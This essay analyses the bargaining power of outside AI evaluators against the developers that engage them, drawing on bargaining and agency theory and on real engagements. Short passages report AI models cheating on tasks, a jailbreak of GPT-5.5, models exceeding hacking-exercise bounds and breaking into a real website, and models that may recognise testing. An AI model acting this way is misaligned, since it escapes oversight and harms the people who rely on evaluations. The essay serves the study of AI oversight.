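# The Bargaining Power of Third-Party AI Evaluators Relative to the Developers That Engage Them

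## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and on what terms

An outside evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a test of the model, or a review of its developer's safety claims, by people who do not work for the developer. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own models first. Before many releases they also give outsiders early access, and they often summarise the outsiders' findings in a system card, a document published with the model that describes what it can do, how the company tested it and which risks remain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes tests the company ran before release under its own safety policy. OpenAI has supported outside testing since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*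 (2025).

Outsiders evaluate AI models because much of the evidence about a model's safety is confidential, and a company that vouches for its own product has an interest in the answer. Publishing more of the evidence would only partly help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that some of the detail should stay secret and that much of it takes an expert to interpret. An outside evaluator sees part of the secret material and explains to everyone else what it means.

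### One engagement from start to finish

In November 2025, METR, a nonprofit research group that measures how much AI systems can do without human help, tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a dated log of the work.

Outside evaluations of unreleased models begin in private. METR (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are handling, and that they refer to it by a codename. OpenAI also has its evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement, and METR tested Codex-Max under one.

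On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development. The next day OpenAI gave METR access to a version that showed the model's reasoning traces, the notes a model writes before it answers, and METR sent OpenAI a questionnaire about the model and the company's use of it. OpenAI provided a newer checkpoint on 7 November and answered the most critical questions on the 10th. On the 11th it told METR to treat the newer checkpoint as final. On the 12th it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th, and published on the 19th, after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text. Six of the log's eight entries record something OpenAI supplied or announced, and two record something METR sent.

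METR tested Codex-Max on 170 software and research tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. The model had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about two hours and 42 minutes, with a margin of error from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. To check for cheating, METR staff read the 27 of 385 runs that an automated monitor had flagged, and rescored 14 as failures.

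From this, METR concluded that six more months of development on the existing trend would carry little risk of AI systems speeding up AI research more than tenfold or keeping themselves running outside human control. The conclusion rested partly on matters METR could not measure. For instance, OpenAI assured METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities and that the company knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR disclosed that it had assumed these assurances were true without verifying them.

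### Testing, reviewing, investigating, auditing

The Codex-Max work was capability testing, which aims to establish what a model can do. Evaluators often want the safeguards off for such tests, since a refusal can hide an ability. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the filter that normally blocks dangerous biology disabled. In other tests, evaluators attack the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

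Reviewing a developer's own risk report is a different kind of work. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence and doubts that one organisation needs to do both, because the skills may have little in common. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which assessed the danger that the model might act against human intentions with catastrophic results. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had reservations about the argument, chiefly because the model may recognise when someone is testing it, which would make Anthropic's tests of its behaviour less sensitive than they appear. For a separate review, of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, the company gave METR a draft of its own internal review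 and answered more than two dozen questions. In such work, the reviewer contributes judgement about evidence that comes largely from the developer.

Some outside evaluators investigate incidents after they happen. In July 2026 METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) defy human intent, and what access they might need. That same summer, two evaluators investigated incidents in which their own test set-ups had given models a route to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the bounds of a hacking exercise, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, discovered that a misconfigured exercise had let a model break into a real website.

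A full audit is more ambitious than any of these. Brundage and colleagues define it as outsiders using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. It covers the whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits also require standards, and the developers' own trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, concedes that technical standards for evaluating the most capable models are lacking.

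The terms are not yet standardized. OpenAI calls a single test an evaluation and the broader judgement based on it an assessment, while Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for everything described here.

### Who the evaluators are

Many of the evaluators that recur in system cards come from the nonprofit sector, and they tend to specialise. METR, which relies on donations, measures autonomy. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio covers biological weapons risks, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave and why.

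Commercial firms such as Irregular and Faculty do similar work. Faculty is a British AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, and testing is one of its several lines of business. Developers also recruit individual specialists. OpenAI, for example, had a panel of them try their own biological scenarios on GPT-5 and score how much more the model would help a novice than an expert.

Government institutes also evaluate models, the most active being the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), founded in November 2024, has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and has issued guidance for third-party evaluators. Governments can offer knowledge of classified fields, which private evaluators mostly cannot. The Frontier Model Forum names those fields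 as an area where developers may lack the data or expertise to test alone.

Evaluators do not always need a developer's agreement to test its models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, three of which had no company involvement. Those three covered models that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had released for anyone to download. The other twelve, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, came from partnerships with the developer.

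### What each side brings

Developers "hire" these evaluators in a loose sense that includes unpaid work in exchange for access as well as paid contracts. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits towards the cost of running its models, and some decline it. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs in some engagements and takes nothing in others. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free tokens, the units of text by which they meter model use. It also uses these for its own research.

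The developer controls most of what an evaluator needs. It has the models, including versions that customers never see. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a version without guardrails, and raw reasoning traces. The developer also has internal records, such as benchmark scores and accounts of incidents inside the company. It can supply computing credits, which matter because a single attempt at a task can use many tokens; METR allowed Codex-Max up to 32 million per attempt. It also decides how much time its staff spend answering questions only they can answer.

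Evaluators, for their part, offer methods and people who know how to use them. SecureBio keeps a private set of test questions and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest, to check that the results are genuine. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outside specialists spare a developer from keeping large teams for every kind of risk, and that they add staff during intensive periods of testing. These contributions are useful, but a rich company could replace many of them by recruiting, and sometimes the developer is the more skilled party. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become after hostile retraining, it ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders only to review them, saying that few organisations beyond the major AI companies had the infrastructure.

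An outside evaluator's credibility is hard for a developer to replace. OpenAI lists building trust among its reasons for inviting external testers, and internal testing cannot produce a statement from someone without a stake in the result. This credibility lasts only as long as readers believe the evaluator was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

### The terms

The developer and the evaluator first have to agree on scope, meaning which dangers the evaluator examines and in which configuration of the model. METR left biological risks and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) out of the Codex-Max evaluation. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope with testers and how it handles their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Access also matters, because a tester who may only send prompts and read replies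 learns less than one who can read the reasoning behind them. METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces in their evaluations of OpenAI models since GPT-5.

The time evaluators get with a model varies widely. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while METR had three weeks with GPT-5. Miclchen gathered these figures from public documents with an AI model's help and some spot checks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks.

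Publication terms determine whether evaluators may report in their own name and what the developer may remove or block before publication. OpenAI's agreements require its written approval to publish. Payment terms set the amount and form of any compensation, and OpenAI and SecureBio both rule out payment that depends on the result.

A contract could require a developer to respond to a bad finding by delaying the release, fixing the fault or at least replying in public. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements cover publication and confidentiality and include no such requirement. Developers sometimes respond anyway. After the gpt-oss review, for example, OpenAI recorded which of the outside reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

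Developers and evaluators negotiate most of these terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues judge that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. How far can an evaluator win better terms than the developer would have offered unasked, and how much can it affect what the developer does with the results? Where does that leverage come from when the developer owns the model being tested?

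## What bargaining power is

Developers currently set most of the terms of third-party evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that this holds whether a developer merely agrees to an evaluation or commissions and pays for one, and that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic". Treating an evaluation as a bargain, and asking what each side would have if the talks failed, helps explain this imbalance and what could change it.

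Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms in an agreement than the other side would freely choose to give. In economic theory it comes largely from the outside option, which is what a party gets if there is no agreement. A developer's outside option might be to engage another evaluator, rely on its own staff or release the model without outside testing. An evaluator's might be to study models that anyone can download or do other research. The better a party's outside option, the less it needs to concede. The sociologist Richard Emerson similarly defined one party's power as the other's dependence on it.

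### Dividing the gains

The standard formula comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), in which the mathematician John Nash imagined two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each fully aware of what the other wants. He required three things of their agreement. First, no other agreement would leave both better off. Second, if their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Third, if they would pick a certain agreement from a long list, they must still pick it after some of the others are removed. Nash proved that only one agreement meets these conditions, the one with the largest product of the two people's gains, where each gain is measured from what that person would have without cooperating.

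If the parties can measure everything in money and pay each other freely, the result is simple. Each gets its outside option plus half the surplus, which is whatever the agreement is worth beyond the two outside options combined. Write V for the value of the agreement, D for the developer's outside option and E for the evaluator's:

Developer's share = D + (V − D − E) ÷ 2

Evaluator's share = E + (V − D − E) ÷ 2

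Suppose an agreement is worth 12 units of money in total. Without it, the developer could get 8 by turning to a rival evaluator, and the evaluator could get 1 by studying public models. That makes 9 between them, so the surplus from agreeing is 3. If they negotiate with equal skill, each takes half the surplus, which leaves the developer with 9.5 and the evaluator with 2.5. The evaluator still gets only about a fifth of the total, because the developer could do nearly as well without it.

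Now suppose a law requires the evaluation before release, and only this evaluator qualifies to do it. The developer's outside option falls to 0, the surplus grows to 11, and the split becomes 5.5 for the developer and 6.5 for the evaluator. If the rival also qualifies, the developer's outside option stays at 8 and the law doesn't improve this evaluator's position. The Illinois law that will require annual audits of large developers from 2028 calls for qualified professionals in general, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it. Such a mandate helps evaluators mainly against developers whose best alternative was no evaluation.

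An evaluator can also gain by being more useful. If better methods raise the value of the agreement from 12 to 14, each side gets 1 more.

### Do unused alternatives count?

In the example, the evaluator is unlikely to go back to studying public models, since that option is worth only 1 and almost any deal is worth more. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that such an option should not affect the split. They call it naive to treat outside options as the starting point in Nash's formula. In their own analysis, which models the bargaining process itself, an outside option affects the deal only if a party would do better by taking it. This prediction performed well against the conventional one in their experiment.

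On this view, two equally patient parties with no alternatives would split the 12 evenly. But the developer can get 8 elsewhere, so the evaluator must give it 8 and keeps 4. The table compares the two predictions, with the developer's share first.

| Situation | Nash's formula | Options count only if better than the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's option 8, evaluator's option 1 | 9.5 and 2.5 | 8 and 4 |
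| Developer's option 8, evaluator's option 3 | 8.5 and 3.5 | 8 and 4 |
| Developer's option 0, evaluator's option 1 | 5.5 and 6.5 | 6 and 6 |

The middle row has a practical implication for evaluators. If Nash's formula is right, an evaluator gets better terms by building even a modest research programme that needs no developer's help, but if the rival model is right, such a programme does not improve the terms until it is worth more to the evaluator than the deal. Under both models, the evaluator does better when the developer loses its alternatives.

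Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that bargaining by alternating offers leads close to Nash's split, provided the modeller picks the right starting point. That choice depends on why the parties want to settle. If they fear that the talks might collapse, the starting point is what each would get from its alternative. If they dislike delay, it is how each fares while the talks continue. Negotiations over pre-release evaluations probably involve some of both. A fixed launch date can end the talks without a deal, which is a reason to give weight to each side's alternative.

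Delay is itself a source of leverage. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that in a simple exchange of offers, a party always gets a larger share by being more patient. If the developer discounts the future at twice the evaluator's rate, and the gap between offers is short, the evaluator gets two-thirds of the gains. A lucrative upcoming launch makes a developer impatient only if the launch has to wait for the evaluator. If the developer can launch anyway, it loses little by stalling, while the evaluator loses days with the model.

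Bargaining power also depends on the procedure. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that in models where one side makes all the offers, that side has all the bargaining power. A developer that presents a standard contract the evaluator can only sign or decline could offer the evaluator barely more than 1 and keep almost 11.

### Bargains without money

An evaluator that refuses fees, such as METR, would have to take its 2.5 as access to the model, time with it and the right to publish, with free tokens as a partial substitute for money.

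Non-monetary terms can be elaborate. In November 2026 Apollo Research agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the conditions. Apollo gets access to selected unreleased models, training records and conversations with OpenAI's researchers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

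The simple formula no longer holds with terms like these. Nash illustrated the problem with Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Under his rule, the best agreement gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Bill hands over a ball that he values at 2 and Jack at only 1, because he has no way of compensating Jack that would lose him less. With money, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack instead, which would raise the total gain from 17 to 18 and give each of them 9.

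When the parties can't pay each other, theorists also disagree about the right split. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different conditions and reached a different unique answer. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. It gives Bill and Jack gains of about 11.2 and 5.3. The two rules agree whenever the parties can pay each other freely, so the choice between them matters only for bargains like those of an unpaid evaluator. For such an evaluator, the split of 9.5 and 2.5 indicates the direction in which outside options push the terms, but the exact figures mean little.

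Some terms are also hard to divide. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes neighbours who want a scout troop. Running it takes one person ten hours a week, and each neighbour thinks it worth eight hours of his own time. They would all gain if the others compensated the scoutmaster, but without a customary way of doing so they may never reach a deal. An evaluator and a developer can fail to agree in the same way over a right to publish that the evaluator values highly and the developer has some reason to withhold. The obvious remedy is to trade it for something else, such as a faster turnaround or stricter security.

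A developer must not be able to pay an evaluator to soften a finding. Such a deal might benefit them both, but it would harm everyone who relies on the report. This is why SecureBio and OpenAI rule out payment that depends on results. The restriction makes bargaining more awkward, but it protects the credibility the developer wanted from the evaluation.

One side can gain without the other losing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that clear access rights benefit both sides, since the evaluator can reach confident conclusions and the developer can specify the safeguards it needs. It also warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could make the assessment less credible. In the example, a developer that pushes for a larger share of the 12 may reduce the total to 10.

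### Power, independence and influence

An evaluator can have the bargaining power to win excellent terms and still have no influence, which is the effect of its work on what the developer or others then do. For example, it might negotiate six weeks with an unreleased model, with the safeguards off and the right to publish its full findings. If it reports a serious weakness, but the developer releases the model on schedule without fixing anything and no customer or official reacts, the evaluator has had no influence.

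An evaluator with poor contract terms can still have great influence. It might have three days, no view of the model's reasoning and no right to publish, and discover on the second day that the model will talk a novice through a dangerous procedure. It phones the developer's head of safety, who stops the release. The call works because of the content of the warning and the developer's own wish to avoid a disaster. The same call to an indifferent company would achieve nothing. How often real findings change a developer's plans is a factual question that can't be answered from the contract terms.

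Independence also differs from bargaining power. It is the freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and report them without fearing or favouring the developer. SecureBio states that it decides its own methods, controls the analysis and write-up, and does not allow developers to redact results to conceal poor performance. An evaluator can have this freedom without any bargaining power. For example, someone who tests a downloadable model without the developer's involvement has made no agreement and so has no terms to obey. Conversely, an evaluator with strong bargaining power could demand high fees and become less independent as it came to rely on them. A developer may also grant independence willingly, because a report that nobody trusts is of little use to it.

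That last possibility makes bargaining power hard to observe. Good terms are evidence of it only if the developer would have preferred to give worse ones. Thezvi points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators, and terms that a company volunteers are better evidence of its goodwill or self-interest than of the evaluators' leverage.

Changes in an offer during talks are more informative, but outsiders rarely see them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes an apparent example. Two people familiar with the discussions said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026. By 8 October, according to one person, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the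 full text of reports. Anthropic also said that evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. Established evaluators may get better terms because they are harder to replace, but trust from earlier work would explain the difference equally well.

### Refusing a bad deal

An evaluator can threaten to walk away if the developer will not improve its offer, but the threat works only if the developer believes it. Binmore and colleagues write in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that an opponent can dismiss a final offer as "mere bombast" unless the party making it would gain by carrying out the threat. Suppose the developer offers the evaluator 2 instead of 2.5. The developer can ignore a threat to walk away because it knows that doing so would leave the evaluator with 1. The developer is in a better position.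 If the evaluator demands more than 4, the developer can credibly threaten to leave because it would do better with the rival.

An evaluator with a public mission may find it especially hard to refuse poor terms. METR's stated mission is to discover and publish evidence about AI risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. If it refuses and the developer releases the model anyway, the world has less evidence than even a hurried test would have produced. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise, including the decision to offer participants a "silent exit option". Redwood Research depends less on such relationships. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, says that losing official relationships with developers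 would be "a bummer" for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

A mission can also make it easier for an evaluator to refuse an agreement. A rushed report from a respected evaluator may reassure people who ought to worry. An evaluator that takes this danger seriously would rather have no agreement than a bad one, so its threat to refuse is credible.

A party can also try to gain bargaining power by limiting its own options. Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than losing the house, so a seller who sees the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

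Evaluators can do something similar with published rules. SecureBio, for instance, reserves the right to decline an evaluation if there is too little protection against harmful use of its tests. Its milder rule for insufficient access to a model is to state the problem in its public report. This is a smaller threat than refusal but a much more believable one, because the evaluator loses little by carrying it out and readers get information they need. A developer with a veto over publication could still block the disclosure.

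Refusing an offer can benefit an evaluator over repeated dealings even if it loses by refusing today. An evaluator that refuses the developer's offer of 2 gives up 1. If the developer then offers 2.5 at every later release, the evaluator recovers the loss after two releases and is ahead from the third. New models arrive every few months, so the wait is short. Refusing fails if the developer switches to the rival for good, or if the evaluator's funders lose patience before it recovers the loss.

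Bargaining power can depend on a party's other negotiations. Schelling observed that a union dealing with many employers can hold firm against one of them by pointing out that a concession would weaken its position with the rest. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could make the same argument about a right to publish. Developers can use it too, since a company that lets one evaluator work without restrictions may expect the others to ask for the same.

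A negotiator can build a reputation for firmness only if others can see both the original demand and the final terms. Schelling noted that a party at a disadvantage may try to keep the relevant public out. Confidential contracts have that effect even when no one intends it, because an evaluator's refusal of bad terms does nothing for its reputation with developers who cannot see it. A developer's public promises work in the evaluator's favour. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". When Reuters reported weeks later that the company had sought such control, readers could compare the demand with the promise.

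## The evaluator as an agent of the developer or the public

The developer and the evaluator negotiate the terms of an evaluation, but customers, officials and the general public may also rely on the report without taking part in the negotiations. Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies people who act on behalf of others, can include these groups in the analysis. It raises the question of whom the evaluator is working for, which the bargaining models leave out.

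### Delegating a task

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service on its behalf and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The paper's main example is a manager who owns only part of the company he runs. If he holds 60% of the shares, each dollar of company money he spends on a nicer office costs him 60 cents and the other shareholders 40 cents.

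The principal can limit the damage by monitoring the agent, and the agent can offer guarantees of good behaviour, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. Both cost money and neither works perfectly, so Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of the spending on monitoring, the spending on bonding and the loss that remains. Suppose a developer engages an evaluator to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator could save money by trying only a few prompts. The developer might monitor the evaluator by asking to see the transcripts, or the evaluator might offer a form of bonding by paying a second team to repeat the tests. Some dangers may still go undetected, and any resulting harm to the developer is part of the remaining loss.

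Jensen and Meckling add that a manager's actions depart further from what the owners want when he costs more to replace. An evaluator that is hard to replace is similarly free to depart from what the developer wants, because the developer's alternatives are poor.

### Hidden effort and hidden knowledge

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how a contract should be designed when the principal sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it. One of his examples is a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The owner can't tell a careless repair from bad luck. A flat wage gives the repairman no reason to take care, while a wage that depends on how long the machine runs makes him bear the risk of breakdowns that aren't his fault.

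In Holmström's example, an owner who could watch the repairman would pay him a flat ¼ and require an effort of 1. Because the owner can't watch, the best contract is a compromise that pays (¼ + x/2)², where x is how long the machine runs. The repairman gets 1/16 if it breaks at once, ¼ if it lasts half a unit of time and 9/16 if it lasts a full unit. Under this contract, he chooses an effort of only ½.

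Holmström also proved that any extra signal, however noisy, can make both sides better off if it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result does not. It helps, for instance, to know whether the part that failed was one the repairman could have fixed. This matters for AI evaluations because a reassuring result could mean either that the model is harmless or that the evaluator did not look very hard. The number of attempts, the computing power spent on each and the transcripts help distinguish the two.

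Sometimes the agent's knowledge is hidden as well as its effort. Holmström considers an agent who learns something about the task after signing the contract but before deciding how hard to work, and finds that informative signals are still valuable. For example, an evaluator may discover after signing that the agreed tests are too easy for the model. It alone then knows that a good score will mean little, and must decide whether to design harder tests.

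The usual remedy for hidden effort is to make pay depend on the result, but SecureBio and OpenAI rule this out. Even a bonus for alarming findings would be a mistake, because it would reward exaggeration. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay towards employees with several tasks and firms that make extensive use of non-financial instruments. An evaluation contract has to rely on the same kind of instruments, such as agreed methods, records that someone can inspect, and the prospect of further work.

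### Who is the principal?

Jensen and Meckling's definition suggests that the developer is the principal, since it chooses the evaluator, signs the contract and sometimes pays. The Frontier Model Forum describes the relationship this way, saying that developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, and that one function of the assessors is to confirm that the developer did its own assessments properly. On this view, the evaluator owes the developer careful, timely and confidential work, and the developer decides whether to also order a public report.

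Brundage and colleagues instead start from the problem that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. If the evaluation exists to solve that problem, the public is the principal, and an evaluator fails in its duty when it leaves readers with a false belief. METR admitted that it had not verified OpenAI's assurances about Codex-Max, which OpenAI already knew but everyone else needed to know.

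The principal could also be a regulator. Under the proposals for verification organisations, a government would license private bodies to check developers against safety goals. The evaluator would then have a duty to the regulator to apply those goals honestly.

The three answers give different verdicts on the same conduct:

| What the evaluator does | If it works for the developer | If it works for the public | If it works for a regulator |
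|---|---|---|---|
| Spends two days on a test that needed ten and reports no danger | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Tells the developer about a serious flaw and agrees to leave it out of the published report | No failure | Failure | Failure if the regulator is not told |
| Tests only what the developer asked for and does not mention the gaps | No failure | Failure | Failure if the standard covers the gaps |
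| Breaks a confidentiality agreement to warn of a grave danger | Failure | Perhaps a duty | Depends on whether it could have told the regulator instead |

An evaluator can accept duties to more than one party, and most evaluators that publish probably do. But under today's contracts, only the developer can readily enforce the duties owed to it. If an evaluator discloses too much, the developer can sue it or decline to work with it again. A reader whom the evaluator has misled usually has no contract with it and may never find out.

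Developers choose and sometimes pay their own evaluators. In their account of financial audits, Jensen and Meckling give a reason for a company to want honest scrutiny even when it hires the auditor. They treat the company's manager as the agent, the investors as the principals, and the audit as a form of bonding. Suppose a company is worth 100 if its manager keeps his promises and 90 if he doesn't. Investors who can't check will pay only 90. If an audit costing 4 convinces them that he will keep his promises, the owner ends up with 96 instead of 90, so he volunteers to pay for the audit.

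The argument depends on the investors' ability to pay less when they are unsure. A hospital that distrusts a developer's safety claims can do something similar by choosing a different model. But someone who falls ill because a model helped a stranger build a weapon never bought anything from the developer, so they could not have responded to doubts by paying less. For the gravest harms, people like this bear much of the risk of an unverified claim, which gives the developer less reason to pay for an audit that would satisfy them.

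Insurers might close part of the gap, since they would charge a developer more if they doubted its claims. According to an article in Fortune (2026), insurance against the risks of the most advanced AI is difficult to offer today because insurers have no trusted outside assessment. The article predicts that independent verification under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make such a market possible. An insurer that had to pay for a catastrophe would be a principal with money at stake and a contract to enforce.

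### A supervisor who may collude

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model in which a principal employs an agent to do some work and a supervisor to report on the agent. The agent knows how favourable the conditions are. If they are good, he can reach his target with little effort, and he would rather the principal didn't know. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the conditions and sometimes learns nothing. It can hide proof but can't invent it. When the proof would hurt the agent, he has a reason to pay the supervisor to report finding nothing, and the principal can't tell this report from an honest one.

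The public (the principal) can prevent a deal between the developer (the agent) and the evaluator (the supervisor) to hide a finding by making honest reporting worth more to the evaluator than the bribe. If a finding would cost the developer 10 in delays and repairs, the developer would give up anything less than 10 to suppress it. Secret favours are inefficient because the parties have to disguise them, so a favour that costs the developer 10 might be worth only 6 to the evaluator. In that case the evaluator will report honestly if doing so is worth more than 6 to it. The favour could be early access to the next model rather than money, and the developer could offer it without mentioning the finding.

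Tirole's model fits a published evaluation better than the two-party model does. If the developer is the only principal, an evaluator that buries a finding at its request is following instructions. In Tirole's model, the same act is collusion against the people who rely on the report, which is the danger critics of developer-paid evaluation have in mind. Buck describes a similar structure when he says an auditor can use a developer's private information to answer a question for an outside stakeholder. The two-party model is still the right one when a developer orders a private test to find flaws before launch, because the developer wants the truth and the main worry is that the evaluator won't work hard enough.

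Unlike Tirole's principal, the public neither designs the contracts nor pays the rewards, so nobody on its side offers the evaluator anything to offset the 6. A licensing regulator could do so by threatening to withdraw the licence of an evaluator that hides findings. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that this would require a public body expert enough to second-guess the evaluators and independent enough to resist powerful companies. The essay argues that a government with such a body would have much less reason to outsource the work.

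The objection is serious, but checking some evaluations is different from doing all of them. Holmström points out that if a check reveals exactly what the agent did, and the penalties can be heavy, even a small chance of a check is enough to make the agent behave properly. A regulator with thirty experts could re-examine one evaluation in ten even if it couldn't carry out all of them. It would still need the expertise to tell a negligent evaluation from an unlucky one, and the developer would have to give it access to the same model the evaluator tested.

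A developer and an evaluator can also collude before the evaluator has any findings to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a favour in return for not investigating. They find that the principal can ignore this possibility if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. That condition is hard to meet when the evaluator is testing an AI agent that carries out long tasks. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, the head of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, calls agents the hardest systems to test because they can meet so many situations. Unless the company has built infrastructure for repeatable tests, he says, an external auditor can at best attack the system or test small components.

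An evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope gives up a lot, even though every sentence of its report can be accurate. But a narrow scope doesn't prove collusion. An evaluator that asked for a month and got three days may have had too little bargaining power to insist on more.

### When burying a finding pays

The best-known account in the auditing literature of how strongly auditors are tempted to collude comes from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) and a companion paper of the same year. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises the reasoning. An auditor learns a great deal about a client in the first year, which makes later audits cheaper. Rival auditors therefore bid less than the first audit costs them and expect to recover the loss from later fees. The auditor that wins the client would lose those future profits if the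 client left, which gives the client bargaining power over it.

However, an auditor that cheats to please one client may lose all its others if they find out. DeAngelo treats the profits from those other clients as a bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught, so a large auditor has more to lose.

A simple version shows how the two pressures balance. An auditor has n clients of equal value and discovers something damaging about one of them. If it reports honestly, that client leaves and n − 1 remain. If it buries the finding, it keeps all n unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses them all. Let p be the probability of exposure. The auditor then keeps n × (1 − p) clients on average, and burying the finding pays when

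n × (1 − p) > n − 1, or p < 1/n.

Suppose an auditor loses one client if it reports a damaging finding, and all its clients if it is caught burying the finding. If the chance of exposure is 10%, an auditor with four clients keeps three by reporting and an average of 3.6 by staying silent, so it has a reason to stay silent. An auditor with 20 clients keeps 19 by reporting and an average of 18 by staying silent, so it does better by reporting. Silence keeps more clients on average only if the chance of exposure is below 25% for the auditor with four clients, or below 5% for the one with 20.

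If the clients differ in value, the auditor's incentive to stay silent depends on the share of its business that comes from the client with the problem. If that client provides 40% of its income, the auditor gains by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below a threshold of 40%, however many small clients it also has. This is a problem for AI evaluators because few companies build the most capable models. METR has worked with five large developers. If they were all equally valuable to it and nothing else mattered, the threshold would be 20%. An evaluator can lower its threshold by finding income elsewhere. For a company like Faculty, which has several lines of business, a single testing contract may be a small part of what it would lose in a scandal.

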